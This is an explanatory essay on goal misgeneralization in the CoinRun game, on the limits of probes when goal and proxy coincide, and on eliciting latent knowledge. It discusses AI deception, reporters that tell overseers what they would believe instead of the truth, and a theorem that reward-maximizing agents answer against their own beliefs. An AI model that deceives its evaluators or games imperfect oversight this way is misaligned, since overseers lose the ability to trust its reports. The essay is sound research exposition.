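# Why a probe cannot tell an intended goal from a proxy when the two coincide in its training data

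## Goals, proxies and probes in the CoinRun example

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its reward. Designers use the reward function to express what they want, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal if that goal earns just as much reward in every training situation. Most such agents are neural networks, so one way to look for an agent's goal is with a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on examples to detect one piece of information in the numbers a network computes. If the intended goal and the other goal always occur together in those examples, it is unclear which one the probe detects. A simple video game called CoinRun illustrates the problem.

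### The game and the moved coin

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of the level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for taking the coin. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, describes Procgen, a collection of games that later included CoinRun. In Procgen, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at each step and picks one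 of 15 actions.

The original test of generalization was to train an agent on one set of levels and try it on others from the same generator. This is a good way to measure the agent's skill, but it can't show which goal the agent is pursuing, because the generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of the test levels too.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin, worth a reward of 10, always stood at the right end next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened across several training runs with different random seeds.

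Such an agent still collects some coins, which might mean that it is partly pursuing them. To check this, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes the agent scored almost the same as with a visible coin, which suggests that it had been running into coins that lay in its way. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that took no account of it would have. So "ignores the coin" describes the behaviour fairly well, though perhaps not exactly. In the recordings on DeepMind's page *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges the monsters, goes to the end of the level, and earns no reward before time runs out.

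### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, in this case the coin. A *proxy goal* is something else that coincides with the intended goal in training, in this case the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization differs from two other kinds of failure. If the agent had got stuck when the coin moved, its capabilities would have failed to generalize, and there would be little reason to say it was pursuing a goal. If the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, the fault would lie in the reward, but in CoinRun they rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

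Goal misgeneralization also has a formal definition, based on the path τ that an agent follows in the new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over goals that an agent might pursue, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability averaged over arbitrary rules for choosing actions without a goal. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small gridworld. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path made up largely of random steps. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun itself the diagnosis relies on observing the agent's behavior.

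Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, so "the agent pursues the end of the level" so far describes only behaviour. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to that description is still to be determined.

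Moving the coin also doesn't quite settle which proxy the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues describe it as "move right", but on an ordinary level, moving right, reaching the end and reaching the final wall coincide wherever the coin is. Researchers could separate them only by using a wall that the agent could walk through. Here, "the end of the level" refers to all of these proxies until the difference matters.

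According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization seems to require training that is varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterward. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they are not sufficient. An agent may still happen to learn the intended goal, and moving the coin in even a small share of training levels makes this much more likely. Which goal an agent will learn from a given training history is still an open research question. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and then offered them pairs of objects that they had never encountered together. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

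### How to build a probe

All of this evidence comes from behaviour, and getting it required changing the game. A probe works from the inside of the network instead. The agent's network receives each image as 12,288 numbers, three colour values for each of 64 by 64 pixels. Successive layers transform these numbers, and the last layer yields a choice of action. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *activations*. Some layers in the agent of Shah and colleagues have 256 units, so at each moment of play such a layer produces a list of 256 unlabelled numbers.

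Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting simple classifiers, called probes, to these lists. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison is apt mainly because fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged. They wrote that each probe can be used to ask whether there is "any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model".

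To fill the blank with "the coin is near", a researcher would go about it like this:

1. Let the agent play a few thousand levels and save states, that is, single moments of play.
2. Run the network on each saved state and record the activations of one chosen layer. Call this list h.
3. Give each state a label y, which is 1 if the coin is near and 0 if it is not. The game program knows where everything is, so no one has to do this by hand.
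4. Fit a classifier that predicts y from h. It never sees the image, only the activations.
5. Test the classifier on states that played no part in the fitting. These should come from other levels, because neighbouring frames of one level are nearly identical.

The simplest classifier for step 4 is a linear probe:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. An output ŷ above one half counts as "near". Since w is a direction in the space of activations, the probe measures how far h lies along that direction. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ), a penalty that grows steeply for confident wrong answers. Alain and Bengio note that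 this is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A linear probe misses some patterns. Suppose the coin is near exactly when one of two activations is high and the other low, whichever way round. No single weighted sum can pick out those cases. A nonlinear probe can, because it puts a small network of its own between activations and answer:

ŷ = σ(v · ReLU(Uh + c) + b)

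The matrix U and the list c form several weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and v combines the results. Comparing this probe with a linear one shows what form the information takes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of how language models represent the truth of medical answers, compares a linear probe with one that has 128 ReLU units at the same layer. A substantial gain from the larger probe would mean that no single direction captures the whole signal.

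A probe is usually scored by its accuracy, the share of held-out states it labels correctly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a typical result, in which a linear classifier reading layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. How impressive such a figure is depends on the baseline. If the coin is near in only one state out of twenty, a probe that always answers "not near" is 95% accurate. An untrained network can also be a stronger baseline than one might expect. In a handwritten digit recognition task, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random weights cut a linear classifier's error from 8% to 2%.

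A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because it reads the answer from the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They fit the same kind of probe to random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, which is a reason to be wary of a nonlinear probe's high score. Belinkov also stresses that a score depends on the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data that trained and tested the probe.

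High accuracy above these baselines shows that the label is *decodable*, meaning that the activations contain enough information to predict it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the network may not use that information, and that the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the labelled property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

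### Two labels for one place

In CoinRun the accompaniment is perfect. To see this exactly, the word "near" needs a definition. Count distance in columns of tiles, and let "the level end" mean the last column before the final wall, the one where the coin stands in training. Then:

- the *coin label* is 1 if the coin is at most five columns from the agent, and 0 otherwise;
- the *level-end label* is 1 if the level end is at most five columns from the agent, and 0 otherwise.

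The table applies both labels to some invented but typical states. In the three moved-coin rows, the coin stands 29 columns before the end.

| State | Columns to coin | Columns to level end | Coin label | Level-end label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, at the start | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Training level, halfway | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Training level, just out of range | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training level, about to finish | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
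| Moved coin, agent next to the coin | 2 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Moved coin, agent has run on to the wall | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moved coin, agent still far from both | 15 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On training levels, the labels in the last two columns match in every row, however many rows the table has, because the coin is always at the end of the level. Taking the coin ends the level, so the agent is never at the end with the coin already gone. The match also depends on how the second label is defined. If it measured the distance to the wall, which is one column past the coin, the two labels would disagree whenever the agent was exactly five columns from the coin.

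*Ambiguous data* are data in which the intended label and the proxy label always match. A *separating state* is a state in which the two labels differ. The table has two separating states, both from the level with the moved coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between whole levels in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (way of choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Otherwise, the level is distinguishing. The level is the natural unit for training an agent, which earns its reward over a whole level. But a probe learns from single states, and a level with a moved coin contains many states like the one in the table's last row, where the labels still agree. The relevant count for a probe is therefore the number of separating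 states, not the number of distinguishing levels.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the coin label using states from training levels, then tests it on fresh levels from the same generator. The probe is 99% accurate, far above every baseline. But the generator also puts the coin at the end of the fresh levels, so the test data are as ambiguous as the probe's training data, and the accuracy doesn't show whether the probe detects the coin or the end of the level.

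## Why coinciding labels cannot fix what a probe detects

The researcher calls the 99% accurate probe a coin probe because its labels came from the position of the coin. Labels based on the position of the level end would have been the same zeros and ones, and so would have produced the same probe. Stating this as a short argument with explicit premises makes it easier to see what would have to change before we could use accuracy to distinguish the two goals.

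### The argument

Write h(s) for the activations in state s, and y_coin(s) and y_end(s) for the two labels.

1. In every state of the training and test data, y_coin(s) = y_end(s).
2. The procedure that fits the probe receives only activations, labels, and settings that do not depend on what the researcher calls the labels.
3. So the procedure receives the same input under either name, and returns the same probe.
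4. The probe's score depends only on its outputs and on the labels of the test states.
5. So the score is the same under either name, and is no evidence for one name over the other.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the other steps. If the procedure involves chance, such as a random starting point, a given random seed produces the same probe with either set of labels, and the range of probes over many seeds is also the same.

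The argument can also be written in terms of losses. Let ℓ be any penalty for a wrong answer, such as the logarithmic one used to fit a linear probe. The *empirical risk* of a probe f is its average penalty over the n states in the data:

R_coin(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(h(s)), y_coin(s))

R_end(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(h(s)), y_end(s))

By premise 1, each term in the first sum equals the matching term in the second, so R_coin(f) = R_end(f) for every probe f. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the same for both labels, and the same probes achieve it.

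A probe fitted to ambiguous data may still detect the coin rather than the level end, meaning that its output follows the coin label in separating states, where the two labels differ. It may instead follow the level end, or do something in between, and its score on ambiguous data would be the same. The difference has no consequences if the probe is only used on ordinary levels, but it matters to someone who wants to rely on the probe after the coin has moved.

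### More data and different probes

An obvious response is to collect more data. To see what this achieves, suppose that a share p of all states are separating states. Let a be the probe's accuracy on the other states, and let c be the share of separating states in which it matches the coin label. The labels are binary and they differ in separating states, so the probe matches the level-end label in the remaining 1 − c. Then:

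accuracy as a coin probe = (1 − p)a + pc

accuracy as a level-end probe = (1 − p)a + p(1 − c)

difference = p(2c − 1)

The number of states does not appear in the difference between the two accuracies. If p is zero, they are equal for a hundred states and for a hundred million. More ambiguous states make the estimate of a more precise, but a is the part the two names share.

The same limit applies to image classifiers. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding misleading features in training images, such as the beds on which photographed cats often lie. The method depends on the training images being representative, because if every cat appeared with a bed, nothing in the images would show which was the stable concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about methods that read concepts from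 activations. Without further assumptions, no model can be expected to separate two completely correlated concepts, whether or not it learns from labels. The paper adds that a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other would be enough in theory, though this doesn't establish how many are needed in practice.

Testing on held-out levels can expose a probe that merely memorised its training levels, but it can't tell the goal from the proxy, because premise 1 covers the test data too. In the terminology of D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the choice of probe is *underspecified*, since many probes pass the same held-out test but would disagree on other data. Hewitt and Liang's comparison with random labels doesn't help either, because it subtracts the same number from the score whether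 the probe is named after the goal or the proxy.

A nonlinear probe does not solve the problem, because the equation R_coin(f) = R_end(f) holds for every function f of the activations, linear or not. A more flexible probe may even make the problem worse, because it can fit the training states perfectly while behaving in almost any way in the separating states.

This suggests using a simpler probe instead, or adding *regularization*, a penalty Ω(f) on large or numerous weights. The fitting procedure then minimises R(f) + λΩ(f), where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty depends only on the probe's weights, so the total is still the same under both names. But unlike more data, simplicity and regularization select one probe from all those that fit equally well, and that one may well follow the coin. This is an *inductive bias*, and a small example shows what it responds to.

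### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, the coin coordinate, is 1 when the coin is near and 0 otherwise. The second, the end coordinate, does the same for the level end. Training levels produce only (1, 1), labeled "near", and (0, 0), labeled "not near". The separating states are (1, 0), where only the coin is near, and (0, 1), where only the level end is near.

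A linear probe computes the score w₁ × coin + w₂ × end + b and outputs "near" if the score is positive. Infinitely many choices of weights classify both training points correctly. With b = −1, for example, a probe with weights (2, 0) uses only the coin coordinate, and a probe with weights (0, 2) uses only the end coordinate. Both score +1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (0, 0), so they have the same average logarithmic penalty, about 0.31, even though they give opposite answers in the separating states.

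A common way to choose among such probes is to take the *maximum-margin* probe, the one whose boundary between "near" and "not near" lies as far as possible from the closest training points. This amounts to finding the smallest w₁² + w₂² for which every "near" point scores at least +1 and every other point at most −1. The point (0, 0) scores b, so b can be at most −1. The point (1, 1) must then have w₁ + w₂ of at least 2. The shortest pair of weights with that sum is (1, 1), so

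w = (1, 1), b = −1

This probe scores 1 − 1 = 0 at (1, 0) and also scores 0 at (0, 1), so both separating states lie exactly on the boundary. The maximum-margin rule picks a single probe, but that probe does not classify the states where a classification would be informative.

Now suppose the network stores the coin three times as strongly, so that the coin coordinate is 3 when the coin is near. The training points become (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the same calculation gives w = (0.6, 0.2) and b = −1. With only the coin near, the activations are (3, 0) and the score is 1.8 − 1 = +0.8. With only the level end near, the activations are (0, 1) and the score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so this probe detects the coin. If the network stores the level end three times as strongly instead, the weights swap and the probe detects the level end.

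In general, if the strengths are A for the coin and B for the level end, the probe's score with only the coin near is

(A² − B²) / (A² + B²)

and its score with only the level end near is the same number with the opposite sign. The stronger coordinate wins, even by a small margin. If the coin is stored 10% more strongly, the score is about +0.1, which is close to the boundary but on the coin's side of it. The name of the label doesn't occur anywhere in the formula. A researcher who labelled the training states "level end near" would get a probe that follows the coin, provided that the network stores the coin more strongly.

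The probe uses the end coordinate, even though the coin coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy, because using both puts the boundary farther from the training points. When the strengths are equal, the boundary of the coin-only probe is 0.5 away from the training points, while that of the mixed probe is about 0.71 away. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed the conditions most favourable to the probe, in which the concept has its own coordinates, separate from everything else, and these are sufficient for 100% accuracy. A "clean" probe uses only the concept's coordinates. If other coordinates happen to predict the label for the training points closest to the clean probe's boundary, the maximum-margin probe gives those coordinates some weight, because doing so widens the margin.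 The correlation needs to hold only for those points, so the result also applies to data that are not fully ambiguous.

Researchers usually fit the logistic probe described earlier, not a maximum-margin probe. They often use *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in many small steps that each reduce the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on data a linear probe can classify perfectly, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, even when no one is trying to maximize the margin. The proof treats b as one more weight, which can shift the solution slightly but doesn't in this example. The direction converges slowly. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction only in proportion to 1/log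 t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the margin as identifying one solution among infinitely many with no training error.

Other ways of fitting select different probes from those that fit the training data equally well. Soudry and colleagues stress that the tendency toward a wide margin, in this sense, belongs to plain gradient descent, and that popular variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, tend toward other solutions. The table shows the results of three penalties on the same data, along with the effect of different strengths. In every row, b = −1 and the probe classifies the training states perfectly.

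| Strength of coin, level end | The fit minimises | Weights | Score, only coin near | Score, only level end near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | sum of squared weights | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1 | sum of squared weights | (0.6, 0.2) | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1, 3 | sum of squared weights | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 3, 1 | sum of absolute weights | (0.67, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| 3, 1 | largest absolute weight | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

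People who ask for a simple probe often have the fourth row in mind. Penalising absolute weights tends to leave most of them at zero, and here it yields a probe that reads only the coin coordinate. The probe looks like a coin detector because the coin coordinate is the stronger of the two. If the coin coordinate had strength 1 and the level-end coordinate had strength 3, the same penalty would yield a probe that reads only the level-end coordinate.

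Strength is also unreliable. Many researchers rescale activations to the same range before fitting a probe. Rescaling turns the points (3, 1) and (0, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the maximum-margin probe goes from following the coin to giving no answer, even though the agent, its behaviour and the labels are unchanged.

Nonlinear probes also have inductive biases, though theorists know less about them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to conduct machine learning research, credits Lyu and Li with extending the maximum-margin result to homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. As with linear probes, the margin selects a solution when the data allow more than one, which is the role *From Approximation to Emergence* gives it.

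A Bayesian would describe the tie-breaker as a prior. If probes f and g give the same probabilities to all the observed labels, then

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

When the goal and the proxy coincide in the training data, the data do not change the odds that the probe detects one rather than the other. Inductive bias can in principle settle the question, but only for someone who has a reason from outside the data to think that the bias favors the right answer. One such reason, if true, would be that the network stores whatever the agent is pursuing more strongly than anything that coincides with it. That is a substantial claim about trained networks, and a probe's score on ambiguous data does not support it.

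### Goodman's grue

Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1950s. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman fixed some future time t and introduced the word "grue". A thing examined before t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. Yet the first implies that the next emerald examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

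Emeralds examined before t correspond to ambiguous states, and those examined later correspond to separating states. Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction. The old riddle was why past patterns should be a guide to the future, while the new one is that the same observations fit many patterns, so "the pattern continues" isn't yet a prediction.

Whether "grue" looks more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. One could object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time and two colours. Goodman answered this by defining a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen.

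For probes, too, simplicity depends on the choice of coordinates. In the example with equal strengths, each state can also be described by the sum (coin + end) and the difference (coin − end), which contain the same information as the old coordinates. The training points are then (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the penalty on absolute weights selects a probe that reads only the sum. A pure coin probe now needs two weights instead of one. In a network, the coordinates are individual activations, which need not match the concepts that a researcher has words for.

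The best-known reply to Goodman is that some starting points are better than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, and that naturalness comes in degrees. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, while grue things are a mixture of green and blue ones. Lewis thought naturalness also restricts what words and thoughts can be about. A word could mean "grue", but other things being equal, an interpretation that uses "grue" is worse than one that uses "blue".

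Lewis applied the idea to desires, which makes it relevant to an agent's goals. He argued that if a person's beliefs and desires only had to make sense of the person's behaviour, given the person's evidence, far too many interpretations would qualify. Starting from any reasonable interpretation, one can pick two possible worlds that are alike in the person's evidence and behaviour, and swap the probabilities and values assigned to them. The new interpretation fits just as well but may be absurd. It might include a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. According to Lewis, naturalness rules out such interpretations. He regarded this as part of what it is to have a desire with a particular content, not as a conjecture about human psychology.

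In CoinRun, this means we can take grue-type goals, such as "reach the coin on levels made before 2027, and the level end on later ones", less seriously than the coin. But the level end is not a goal of that type. It is a kind of place, just as the coin is a kind of object, and its definition contains no switch from one thing to another and doesn't mention the coin.

 

Naturalness rules out some candidates for what a probe detects, but it does not settle the choice between a sensible intended goal and a sensible proxy. Counting the "or"s in their definitions does not rank one above the other, because neither definition contains any.

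Naturalness and good induction also may not go together as neatly as the reply requires. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) offers a counterexample. Call a thing "eblack" if it emits no visible light and "ewhite" if it emits white light. Both are easier to define in physical terms than "green", which depends on how a surface emits and reflects light under normal conditions. Now call a thing "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is eblack, or exists wholly after 2100 and is ewhite. Pruss argues that "eblite" is much more natural than "green" in Lewis's sense, because its physical definition is still shorter. Yet nobody would infer from today's eblite emeralds that the next century's emeralds will emit white light. Naturalness could be measured in some other way, but that measure would need its own defence.

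Once a probe has been fitted, w and b determine its output in every state where the goal and the proxy differ. In the two-coordinate example, w and b depend on how strongly the network stores each coordinate. Metaphysical naturalness would therefore affect the result only if networks stored natural properties more strongly, which is another claim that someone would have to test.

### Two senses of "circular"

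People sometimes call probing for a goal circular. The word covers two different problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

One problem is that the labels for the goal and the proxy are identical in the training data. If a researcher concludes that a probe detects the coin because its output matches labels called "coin", the conclusion rests only on the name. The researcher can solve this by testing the probe on states where the two labels differ, for example by moving the coin and seeing which label the probe's output follows. This test doesn't require knowing the agent's goal.

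The other problem arises when the label is meant to be the goal itself. To train a probe for "the agent is pursuing the coin", rather than "the coin is near", someone must label the states in which the agent is pursuing the coin, which requires already knowing the agent's goal. Moving the coin doesn't supply these labels. If the coin is in column 15 and the level ends in column 44, the game program can report both positions, but not which one the agent is heading for.

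Research on detecting deception in language models has run into the second problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) study *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have suitable ones. Labeling an example requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and they consider such claims difficult to establish at best and perhaps underdetermined for current models.

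They illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. On an ordinary day, both explanations predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, one would have to see what the dog does in a separating state, such as when the owner is obviously sceptical.

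Role-play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from a test called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks about a security breach that the agent has reason to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and tone of voice. MASK scores this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. If it didn't, it was writing fiction and not trying to deceive anyone.

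Researchers can get firmer labels by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If this contains a plan to deceive, the label "deceptive" is hard to dispute. But Smith and colleagues point out that any deception the model does not write down then gets the label "honest". In such data, "deceptive" and "deceptive in writing" always coincide, so no score can show which of the two a detector picks up.

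If a CoinRun agent has one fixed goal, the correct goal label is the same in every state, either "coin" throughout or "level end" throughout. A probe with all its weights at zero and a suitable constant b then predicts the label perfectly without using the activations. If the researcher had the goal wrong, such a probe would predict the wrong label equally well, since that label would be constant too. A goal probe has nothing to learn from a single agent of this kind, because the agent's states provide no contrast between pursuing the coin and not pursuing it. A probe can only learn information that varies from state to state, like the distance to the coin.

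The goal label varies only if the data come from several agents with different goals, or from one agent whose goal changes, for example because an instruction tells it what to fetch. Someone must then establish which goal each agent has, or has under each instruction. Ordinary CoinRun levels cannot be used for this, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there.

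## Formal limits on learning a goal or an honest answer from ambiguous training

The argument about coinciding labels applies equally to a small probe, a whole agent, or a system that answers questions in English. Researchers have developed this argument most fully for honesty, where the intended solution is to report what the system has worked out and the proxy is to report what a person would believe.

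### A diamond and two ways of answering questions

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI runs the building. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so the information should be somewhere in its internal computation. Getting an AI to report such information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

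The obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is in effect a large nonlinear probe that answers in words. People train it on easy cases, where they can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own model of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have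 identical loss. The vault's owner most needs the answer when a theft leaves no trace that a person could notice, and in those cases the two reporters differ.

### Better data and regularization

Christiano and colleagues consider two kinds of remedy. One is to find training cases that are labeled correctly but that an observer would get wrong. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who sees only the video and the actions, and then label the case. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9. The observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

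The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. It agrees with the operator's labels throughout training, but it would miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. The new data include cases where the truth differs from what an ordinary observer believes, but none where it differs from what a very careful observer believes. Likewise, some of the possible proxies in CoinRun still coincide with each other after the coin is moved.

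*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, with the quality stated in the input, so that in deployment one can ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A range of evaluators carries more information than a single one, but if none of them was ideal, the model has to extrapolate. The trend from careless to careful evaluators could continue toward the truth or toward an even more careful human.

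The other remedy is regularization intended to favour the translator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a conversion for each concept, so a penalty on complexity might select the translator. The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model of the world, but the translator's grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, translating those into "the diamond is in the room" may take a longer description than human reasoning does, and the penalty then selects the simulator. As with the two-coordinate probe, the tie-breaker depends on something other than the property people care about.

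After publishing the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center invited other proposals and received 197. One idea in its *ELK prize results* is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations have barely moved. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the simulator's jump from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the activations don't vary smoothly with the world. For example, if a predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, a tiny change in its activations could turn "stolen" into "not stolen".

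These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible predictor for which it would fail, however unlikely that predictor is. The counterexamples therefore show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, but they don't establish how often the methods would work in practice. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

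### From counterexamples to theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry and prove results about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an environment as a diagram of variables and causes, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. An environment can have different versions, called distributions. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end in one distribution and can be anywhere in another. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them.

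Their central definition is *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let U be the training reward, Ũ some other reward, and S the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

optimal policies for U = optimal policies for Ũ, on every distribution in S

The definition doesn't require the rewards to match. In ordinary CoinRun levels, a reward of 10 for taking the coin and a reward of 3 for reaching the level end make the same policies optimal. The definition is stricter than that of a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that policies optimal under one reward also be optimal under the other, and not the reverse. In two environments about a mouse and some cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that every training method scored well on non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels it had trained on, so the methods had to be compared on the other levels.

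Friedl and colleagues then prove a general result, their Lemma 1. Suppose that training is ambiguous between U and Ũ, that pursuing Ũ goes very badly for U on some other distribution, and that training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S. Then training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is short, and CoinRun is enough to follow it:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for reaching the level end on every possible level.
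2. On training levels it is also optimal for taking the coin, because of the ambiguity.
3. So it is robustly capable in training, and by assumption training may produce it.
4. On a level with the coin in the middle, it runs on to the end and misses the reward.

Two theorems apply this kind of reasoning to honesty. In the paper's example, an agent predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator believes is correct. The term generalizes "human simulator" because the evaluator may also be a machine.

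Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes *learnable mistakes* in training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's opinion sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, an agent might be 95% sure that a piece of code is faulty, but the fault is of a kind that the engineer evaluating it passes 80% of the time. Answering "correct" earns the reward with probability 0.8, and answering "faulty" earns it with probability 0.2, so an agent that maximizes reward answers "correct" against its own belief. Under the theorem's assumptions, every robustly capable agent is dishonest in this way. Random slips are less harmful. If the engineer judged the code correctly but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, answering "faulty" would earn the reward with probability 0.86, so the agent would still maximize reward by answering honestly.

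This failure differs from the one in CoinRun because the data do separate the two goals, but training rewards the wrong one. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to move the coin during training and keep rewarding the agent for reaching the end of the level.

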